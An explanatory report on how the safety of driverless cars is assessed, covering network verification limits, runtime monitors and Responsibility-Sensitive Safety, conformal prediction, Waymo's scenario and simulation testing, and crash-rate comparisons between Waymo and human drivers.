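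Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool had one recorded wrong answer and the tool in fourth place had 94. The runner-up had none, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts may miss errors, because many of the problems have no known answer, and the organisers can usually catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

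### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

Engineers can write down properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that processes camera images, a useful property would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to define that set as a formula over pixels. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

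Delseny and colleagues list specifiability among the seven main challenges of certifying machine learning. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that engineers turn to machine learning precisely when they can't program a function directly. The same researchers consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for learned models, partly because the specifications don't exist.

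Researchers therefore prove a narrower claim, that small changes to one image the network labels correctly will not change its label. Such a proof is useful against an attacker who makes small changes to pixel values. But if a pedestrian takes a single step, thousands of pixels may change by far more than 8/255, which would put the new image outside the region the proof covers. The camera movements in the table are also small, and some are a hundredth of a millimetre.

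A more promising idea is to replace the pixels with a few meaningful quantities. Another benchmark in the competition uses a generator, a network that draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen value. The winning tool proved 8 of 21 such claims and refuted 12. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can draw, and nobody can prove that those include every vehicle on a real road.

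Proofs are more useful for small networks that control a machine than for networks that interpret images. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, the winning tool reported proofs for 34 of 50 properties and counterexamples for the other 16. Such a proof assumes that the speeds and distances are correct, even when a camera network supplies them.

### A simple component around the network

If engineers can't prove enough about a network, they can limit what it can do. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the system in use and triggers a safe response when a limit is crossed. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage, because the network can act only within the limits. The cage can be an ordinary program of a few rules, which an inspector can read and a verifier can check.

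The best-known version is the simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it so that they could try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, such as a driving network, which normally runs the machine and which nobody has proved safe.
- A simple safe controller, which can bring the machine to a halt or keep it stable.
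- A monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

A monitor in a car might check several times a second whether the car could still stop in clear space after carrying out the network's next action. If it couldn't, the safe controller takes over from the network and brakes. The monitor can also hand control back to the network once the car is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

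*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller need not match the learned controller's abilities, so engineers can keep it small enough to verify. But the proof holds only if the monitor switches early enough and the safe controller has somewhere safe to go. An emergency stop on an empty road is easy to justify, but the Waymo that stopped just beyond a freeway entrance ramp created a hazard.

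Monitors also tend to check only the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mostly check for collisions, the edges of the drivable area and whether a manoeuvre is feasible, and proposes also checking whether the car can still complete its journey. This matters for justified trust because a monitor that brakes whenever a situation is uncertain might prevent crashes but make the car useless and surprise the drivers behind it.

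### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor needs a rule for what counts as too close. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that define safe distances, dangerous situations and the proper response to them. When one car follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂

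or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's reaction time. During that time the rear car might still be accelerating at up to a. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the front car brakes at no more than b₂.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The other values are illustrative: a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one.

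| Part of the formula | Metres |
|---|---|
| Distance covered during the reaction time | 6.9 |
| Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.3 |
| The rear car's braking distance | 27.7 |
| Less the front car's braking distance | −12.1 |
| Minimum safe distance | 22.8 |

If the rear car keeps this distance and brakes as soon as the rule requires, it can't hit the front car, even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as its limit allows. The proof uses ordinary mechanics and holds whether a person or a network chooses the speed.

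The result depends on the numbers being right. On a wet road where the rear car can only be guaranteed to brake at 3 m/s², the minimum distance is 32 metres, so the system needs an accurate estimate of how slippery the road is. If the front car is travelling at 40 km/h but the perception software measures 50, the correct minimum is 27.2 metres, and a car that keeps 22.8 metres is more than four metres too close. If the software doesn't detect the front car at all, it has no distance to check. RSS therefore proves that a driving decision is safe assuming the car's estimate of its surroundings is correct. Engineers can choose pessimistic values to allow for errors, but the larger gaps encourage other drivers to cut in.

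RSS also relies on other people. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) turns its distance rules into theorems for formal proof. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both are responsible for avoiding the collision, and the safe distance assumes that both will brake. If the oncoming driver is asleep, the theorem doesn't apply. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee only that the car won't cause a crash, so it could still be in one. This is a reasonable limit for a proof, since no car can prevent every crash that others cause, but a person on the pavement cares about being hit regardless of who is to blame.

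### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor warns when an input looks unlike the training data. A common design compares the network's internal numerical summary of a new image with its summaries of the training images and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Setting the threshold is difficult because unfamiliar images are rare. A hypothetical detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of familiar ones. At ten images per second, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about 1 percent of the alarms are genuine. Engineers could make the car wait for five alarms in a row before reacting, but at 50 km/h it would travel about 7 metres in that time.

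An input's unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably show whether the network will get it wrong. A network may correctly handle a bright pink lorry although it has never seen one, and may miss a pedestrian in an everyday pose who resembles thousands in its training data. A monitor that predicts errors directly, like Zimmermann and Holzbach's, is closer to what a car needs, though theirs still fails to catch some of the network's misses.

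### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into a margin with a statistical guarantee. Two tools in the verification competition offer it for networks too large for their exact methods.

Suppose that engineers want a margin of error for the estimated distance to the car ahead. They collect n new examples for which they know the true distance, calculate the size of the network's error on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a tolerated failure rate α, the margin q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee for the next example is

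P(the true distance is within q of the estimate) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 1 percent, q is the 990th smallest error. If q is 1.8 metres, the true distance will be within 1.8 metres of the estimate with a probability of at least 99 percent. An RSS monitor could subtract 1.8 metres from the measured gap to allow for this error.

The proof makes no assumption about how good the network is, but a poor network gets a wide margin. It requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning all orderings of the 999 old examples and the new one are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and in 990 of them it is no larger than q.

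The guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 90 percent of the examples are from daytime and 10 percent from night, a margin that always holds by day but fails one time in ten at night still meets the 99 percent target. Low failure rates also require a lot of data. For a failure rate of one in a million, the engineers need at least 999,999 examples, because with fewer, no error ranks high enough to serve as the margin.

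Distribution shift breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, which is that the next example's error is equally likely to take any rank. If the 999 examples come from clear days and the next one from fog, its error is likely to rank near the top. If a fifth of the errors in fog exceed 1.8 metres, the bound holds only 80 percent of the time in fog, and the method doesn't detect this. Engineers can recalibrate once they have foggy examples, but they can't know how often the bound will hold in conditions they haven't encountered. Successive images from one drive cause a similar problem because they resemble each other more than they resemble images from other drives.

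### Shared blind spots

A runtime monitor may be no help if it relies on the same sensors as the network. If low sun blinds the camera, the monitor and the network fail together.

Many runtime monitors rely on the output of the network they are supposed to check. A monitor that checks the planned path against the network's own list of objects will approve a path through a pedestrian who isn't on the list. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computing components remain vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned systems, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces shared failures.

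Even a small overlap between the network's misses and the monitor's greatly reduces the monitor's benefit. Suppose that each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1 in a million. If a tenth of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor miss, such as mud over a shared sensor window, both miss about 1 in 10,000. Adding the monitor then reduces missed obstacles by a factor of about ten instead of a thousand.

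The best reply is to give the monitor a different sensor and an easier task. It only has to detect whether something solid is in the car's path, without having to recognize pedestrians. Engineers can define that condition in terms of distances measured by lidar or radar, which avoids much of the specification problem. In the *FuzzRisk* simulation, the parking system used roughly this method to avoid a cow that its object detector had missed.

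That reply covers collisions with things already in the way, but not a red light, which is never in the car's path, or a child on the kerb who is about to run after a ball. To handle those, the car has to interpret what its sensors detect, and a monitor that checks the interpretation faces the same difficulties as the network. Heavy rain or spray can also degrade several kinds of sensor at once. So engineers who claim that a monitor catches the network's mistakes have to measure how often the two fail together, in conditions where both are likely to fail.

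## Simulation and scenario tests before release

A driving network and its monitor are most likely to fail together in situations that are rare on real roads and too dangerous to stage there, such as a child running out from behind a van in front of a moving car. Developers therefore recreate these situations in simulators and on test tracks closed to public traffic before they let a car drive with nobody at the wheel.

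### How a scenario test works

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the test Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The test covers emergencies that somebody else starts, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck into the car's path.

Engineers find such scenarios by combining types of road user, manoeuvre and junction. They discard combinations that can't occur in the ODD and check the rest against crash databases, dashcam footage and Waymo's own recordings. Waymo already had a library of scenarios from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as Chandler, so the engineers added scenarios in which people break out of a crowd or scooter riders swerve out of a crosswalk.

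They then vary the details, such as the car's speed and the moment when the pedestrian jumps. Ten details with ten values each would give ten billion versions, so Waymo tests a selection. It concentrates on versions in which a good driver would avoid a crash but one who reacts more slowly would not.

For most scenarios, trained staff act out a less dangerous version on a closed course while a car records it with its sensors. Mannequins replace people when the scene is too risky. In the simulator, engineers can shift the recorded road users until a safe pass becomes an emergency. They generate artificial sensor data for scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light rail trains. The driving software then runs in closed loop on the recorded or artificial data. The simulator adds realistic processing delays, because software that reacted instantly would perform unrealistically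 well.

Finally, the engineers compare the result with that of a model of a human driver in the same situation. The full set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also simulated real crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler between 2008 and 2017, then reran each one with Waymo's software replacing one human driver at a time.

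In 52 runs the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash, and avoided every collision. In 39 runs it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react, and it prevented 82 percent of the collisions and made another 10 percent less severe. In the remaining three runs, or 8 percent, another vehicle hit the car from behind, much as in the original crashes. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the software avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20 runs that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

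The perfect result for initiators is less surprising than it sounds, because a crash that began when a driver ran a red light would not happen if software that stops at red lights replaced the driver. Avoiding such crashes would still save lives, but it requires no skill in an emergency.

Replaying human crashes also can't show which driver is safer overall. If two equally dangerous drivers never made fatal mistakes in the same situations, each would avoid all of the other's crashes. The Chandler study estimates how many human crashes the software would prevent, but a collection of human crashes doesn't include new ones that software might cause, such as the fatal Uber test crash of 2018.

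Scanlon and colleagues caution that the software's performance might vary, because they had only police reports to work from and simulated each case once.

### The attentive reference driver

Every human responder in the Chandler study had failed to avoid a fatal crash, so doing better than them is a low bar. Waymo's researchers therefore modeled a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, which they call NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). No real driver matches this model all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

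The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops:

response time = a + b × time the surprise takes to unfold

The reference driver responds faster to a car that suddenly swerves across the road than to one that drifts over slowly. The researchers chose a and b to fit data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Lowering a makes the reference driver respond faster and the test stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The engineers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count whichever works best, although a human driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

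Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with this model in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes (*Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*). The software prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, while the reference driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84 percent. The difference of two collisions could easily be luck, but even matching an always-attentive driver would be a good result.

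The reference driver entered each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers only how each reacted. Reactions may not have been the software's main advantage. In the Chandler study, the software prevented about 32 collisions as responder, but only 12 of them appear among these conflicts. In the other 20, it apparently never got into a conflict, perhaps because it had kept a longer gap.

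Waymo applied the same standard to its 13,000 scenarios. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the software had to avoid both collisions and serious injuries at least as well as the reference driver, so good results with cars couldn't make up for bad ones with pedestrians. The software passed, though Kusano and colleagues don't report by how much.

The test leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. It also leaves out the risk that another vehicle hits the car after it has stopped or changed lanes to avoid a collision. The crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, in which an SUV tried to drive around a stopped Waymo, shows that this risk can matter.

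### Importance sampling

Passing every test in a library of 13,000 scenarios doesn't give a crash rate, because the library doesn't include how often each scenario occurs on the road. Engineers could estimate the rate by simulating ordinary traffic and counting crashes, but crashes would be as rare in the simulator as on real roads. With importance sampling, they make dangerous events much more common in the simulator, then give each crash less weight to compensate.

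Suppose the vehicle ahead of a car brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The car crashes in 1 percent of those cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one per million encounters. If engineers make the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all simulated runs, hard braking is 5,000 times as common as in real encounters, so each simulated crash should count as 1/5,000 of a crash.

| In 10,000 simulated encounters | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
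|---|---|---|
| Encounters with hard braking | 1 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/5,000 |
| Expected crashes after weighting | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both columns give a rate of one crash per million encounters. But 10,000 encounters in natural traffic would nearly always produce no crash, while the altered traffic produces about 50, enough for a reasonable estimate. In general, if run x has probability P(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in altered traffic, the estimate from n runs is

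crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that end in a crash

The estimate is right only if the altered traffic includes every kind of event that can cause a crash, and if the natural probabilities of those events are correct. Suppose a load falls off a lorry in one encounter in a million, and the car always hits it. If all other crashes together also happen once in a million encounters, the true crash rate is two per million, but a simulator without falling loads will put it at one per million. Similarly, if real drivers brake hard three times as often as the engineers assumed, the estimate for those crashes is three times too low. More runs would narrow the margin of error in both cases without correcting the estimate.

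Real traffic is much harder to alter well than this example, because many vehicles can each do many things at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make the alterations. The simulated vehicles around the test car behave normally most of the time. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The researchers removed uneventful driving, which made up more than 99 percent of the time steps, from the training data because it contains almost no information about crashes.

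In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The driving software crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests in natural simulated traffic. Measuring that rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence, requires about 30 crashes, or 190 million tests. In the altered traffic, the software crashed about 20,000 times as often, and an average of 91,000 tests gave the same precision. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates for each type of crash agreed with those in natural simulated traffic.

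The team also tested a real car on two test tracks, with computer-generated vehicles added to its surroundings. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each without the method.

Simulation could greatly reduce the hundreds of millions of miles that a road test might take, but only if the simulated traffic is realistic. Feng and colleagues checked their results against simulated traffic built from recordings of real driving, not against crashes on real roads. They varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but left out conditions such as weather. The training method also matters. When they tried an alternative, the simulated crash rate was too low.

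### TeraSim

Some of the same researchers at the University of Michigan later built a broader simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It includes drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and construction zones, and the researchers adjusted how often people make dangerous mistakes so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics. They tested the planner from Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver.

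The simulator gave the planner the true state of the traffic lights and surrounding objects, so a better object detector wouldn't have prevented the crashes. The planner would presumably do worse with real cameras.

The comparison has weaknesses. The human rate is close to RAND's figure for reported crashes, but a simulator can record every contact, including bumps that nobody would report. The simulated drivers may also be too careless. In one run, a vehicle cut in sharply and the test car braked to a stop. The test car then set off so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues partly blame the planner's caution, but a real driver might have noticed the slow car in time.

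Even if these problems made the estimate a hundred times too high, the planner would still crash about 20 times as often as a human driver. This is good evidence that the planner isn't ready for unsupervised driving. But if a simulator put a planner's crash rate slightly below the human rate, the same problems could easily reverse the conclusion.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulated sensor data can be too clean, or wrong in ways that affect a network's output. Waymo mostly uses recorded sensor data in its scenario tests, but it used simulated data for the Chandler crashes. It checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track, running the same software and using soft mannequins. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. In most runs, the simulated car must also be at least as far along as the real one at the same moment, so that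 the simulator doesn't exaggerate how early the car slows down.

This check is sensible because it targets errors that would make the car seem safer than it is. But it covers about one scenario in 200, and only those in which the car can hit a soft target, which excludes high-speed collisions between two cars.

The behaviour of simulated people is harder to check. In a pilot test for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), researchers used the default settings of a common model of how drivers follow the car ahead. No simulated vehicles touched, because the model keeps very large gaps between them. Any software tested among such drivers would look safe. The researchers had to add a range of drivers, from timid to aggressive, before they could study the risk.

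Assumptions about how other people would react can also decide whether a simulated event counts as a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated what its car would have done if a test driver hadn't taken over. If the simulated car ended up in the same place as a recorded road user, the engineers sometimes had to model how that person would have reacted. If the modeled person braked in time, the event was a near miss instead of a crash.

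A scenario library also contains only what engineers have thought of or seen. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing in which its software was the responder and found that its library didn't cover 106 of them (25 percent). Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers hadn't anticipated. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps. Kusano and colleagues rightly emphasise that the library already covered most of the events, but it probably still lacks the rarest scenarios.

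Researchers have developed many ways to search for such gaps automatically. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies on rare and dangerous driving situations, and most of them identified or generated such situations. A search can find surprising combinations, like the cut-in and slow restart in TeraSim, but only of things the simulator already contains. The review lists limitations that these studies report, including unrealistic scenarios, unrealistic behaviour by other road users and the gap between simulation and reality.

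Developers may also tune their software to the test. Waymo keeps a finite set of scenarios so that it can compare one release with the next, and its engineers can run the same set while developing the software. Each time they fix a scenario that the software fails, the score becomes a worse guide to how the software will handle unfamiliar ones. Keeping some scenarios secret from the developers could reduce the problem.

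The score can also mislead developers. One new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the old one, although it braked earlier and harder. The old version had braked only lightly and passed close to them. Waymo's reviewers accepted the new version, which still met the standard, because they considered its behaviour more cautious. A team that looked only at the number of collisions might have kept the old version.

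### Learned simulators

Many newer simulators learn how traffic looks and behaves from recordings. The most ambitious are world models, neural networks that generate video of a drive and change it in response to the car's actions. They could make simulated streets look much more realistic. But according to Sun and colleagues, the simulated vehicles often behave unrealistically or break the laws of physics, and this gets worse the longer a simulation runs. World models therefore suit short scenarios better than estimating a crash rate over thousands of miles.

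A learned simulator can also suffer from distribution shift. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a driving network on human driving in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The network reached its destination in 42 percent of scenarios. After it practised in a simulator built from Singapore's road map, it succeeded in over 90 percent. Simulated drivers that learn only from Boston will probably represent people in Singapore poorly too. Wang and colleagues warn that world models may also be inaccurate for cities they haven't been trained on.

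Crashes are a particular problem because they are rare in recordings of ordinary driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes *CrashSim*, a generator that addresses this by using data on real crashes. Its simulated drivers form an intention, notice the danger, react and collide. The time they spend on each stage matches real crashes more closely than it does in competing generators. This makes the crashes more useful as test scenarios, but it doesn't show how often such crashes would happen.

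### Simulated and real crash rates

The most direct test of a simulator is whether its crash rate matches the real one. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports this comparison for two formulas that describe random variation in driving. One is the bell curve, in which a deviation of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three. The other is a shifted power law, in which the probability of a large deviation falls much more slowly as its size increases. The simulator with the bell curve significantly underestimated crash rates, while the one with the power law gave rates consistent with real data for both human drivers and automated vehicles.

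The result suggests that a simulator can reproduce ordinary driving well and still badly underestimate crashes, because crashes depend on rare extremes. The result is weaker evidence that automated vehicles are safer. Their simulated crash rate was lower, but the researchers based the human drivers on highway recordings and the automated vehicles on Waymo's data, so the two groups drove in different conditions.

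A simulator can also match real data because it was tuned to do so. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave simulated drivers a chance of briefly overlooking a vehicle, traffic light or sign, and adjusted the chances until the rate, types and locations of crashes agreed with Michigan's crash records. This makes the simulator more realistic, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because the tuning used the same records. A correct crash rate among simulated human drivers also doesn't show that they would react realistically to a driverless car.

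A prediction made in advance would be a stronger check, and Waymo already produces suitable estimates. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes simulated deployments, which the company uses to estimate the collision rate its cars would have had, and explains that Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient by itself. If the company published an estimate for each software version before release and the actual rate afterwards, outsiders could see how accurate its simulator is. Waymo's fleet drives enough that they wouldn't have to wait long for results on the more common types of crash.

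## Crash records of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Once driverless cars carry passengers every day, researchers can measure their crash rate instead of predicting it, by dividing crashes by miles driven. Comparing that rate fairly with the rate for human drivers is hard because companies have had to report nearly every driverless crash, however minor, while people often leave even injury crashes unreported. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

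### Which crashes to count

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued the Standing General Order, which requires American companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For the first four years, companies had to report them however slight the damage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

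Records of human crashes come mostly from the police, who never hear about many of them. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 60 percent of crashes that damage only property and 32 percent of those that injure someone. Dividing the number of crashes companies report by the miles their cars drive, and comparing that rate with one based on police records, would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

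In June 2025, NHTSA narrowed the order. A company no longer has to report a crash that injures no one and causes less than $1,000 of damage, unless only one vehicle was involved or the automated car struck something. So a company must still report when its driverless car bumps another car, but may not have to when another driver bumps the driverless car. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it has stopped comparing rates of minor damage because no data on human drivers follow the same rule.

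The remaining comparisons use outcomes that are harder to overlook: any injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. To identify serious injuries and deaths, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. The human figures use the same test. All the outcomes include people outside the Waymo, and Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault.

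### Building the human baseline

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which a fair comparison of deaths must also do. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

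According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, the national average overstates the risk of a fatal crash in Boston by a factor of three and understates it in Memphis by the same factor. Across 50 regions, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. For injuries, the calculation is roughly

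human baseline = (1 / 0.68) × Σ wᵢ × (cᵢ / mᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in area i, cᵢ is the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported injury crashes there, and mᵢ is the number of miles people drive there. Dividing by 0.68 adds the 32 percent of injury crashes that the police never hear about.

Suppose that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 60 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets, which is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If the fleet's own rate is 2.8, it equals the human average but is 36 percent lower than the human rate for that mix.

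Waymo can't make the same adjustment for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than other cars do, the baseline is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

The table covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five urban areas. The crash counts are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

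| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |

The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, so chance could have affected it noticeably. The exact 95 percent Poisson interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent, which would be very large even at the lower end.

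The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't obtain a police report before it publishes. Waymo's figures to December 2025 and to March 2026 also imply about three serious crashes, so it apparently had none in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20. That may be luck or real improvement, but late police reports would produce the same pattern. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 percent.

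The injury figure rests on many more crashes, but it depends on the correction for unreported ones. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower than the human rate of 2.56 per million miles, though correcting widens the gap. The correction matters more for how the company describes its benefits. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number counts prevented crashes, and about 330 of them exist only because of the correction. Because the correction is a national estimate that may not fit Waymo's cities, "at least" is too strong.

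### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made their own comparison. They read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the side of the car. This replaced estimating how many crashes people fail to report. A crash was reportable if an airbag deployed, but probably not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

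Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving, plus two with unusable descriptions, which left 736. They judged that 22 percent of these were reportable or possibly reportable. Of that group, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

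Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period and had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The researchers admit that judging written descriptions is subjective, but mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. To explain the gap, the mistakes would have to include wrongly dismissing about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes the researchers considered too minor. They also counted every "maybe" as reportable, which works against Waymo.

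The IIHS study's method is more independent of Waymo than its data, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Waymo's safety page also quotes IIHS's chief research officer praising the company's openness. Still, IIHS used another method to match the records, for roughly the first fifth of Waymo's current mileage, and also found a large difference.

### Why the San Francisco figures differ

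The results vary by city. *Rise of the machines* puts Waymo's crash rate 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and only 35 percent below in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly above the human rate, by 3 percent according to the study and 4 percent according to the accompanying IIHS press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

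The Austin figure comes from two crashes in just over half a million miles. It is compatible, by the same Poisson method, with anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it, so it can't show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers there.

San Francisco needs more explanation because Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The table gives rates per million miles. By design, the last row combines the least favourable figures for Waymo from the two sources.

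| San Francisco comparison | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | 2.40 | 1.56 | 35% lower |
| IIHS, injury crashes, 2021–2024 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% lower |
| Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% lower |
| IIHS's human rate with Waymo's own rate | 1.27 | 0.67 | 47% lower |

Much of the gap comes from comparing different outcomes. The 35 percent figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and according to Waymo's release notes, California police records systematically miss many of those. The IIHS data are consistent with this, since human drivers had 3.30 recorded crashes without a known injury per million miles in Phoenix but only 1.13 in San Francisco. If San Francisco had the same ratio of all crashes to injury crashes as Phoenix, its human crash rate would be about 4.4 per million miles, and Waymo's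 rate would be 65 percent lower than that. However, some of the difference between the cities arises because Arizona's legal reporting threshold was $300 of damage and California's was $1,000.

For injuries alone, the two sources are closer, with reductions of 76 percent for IIHS and 90 percent for Waymo, but Waymo's human baseline is more than five times IIHS's. Correcting for unreported injuries would raise IIHS's baseline only from 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urbanised area, including places outside the city, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo also counts more injuries against its own cars, because it includes any alleged injury, whereas IIHS left out many minor complaints. The periods also differ, and IIHS's driverless rate of 0.31 comes from only about five crashes.

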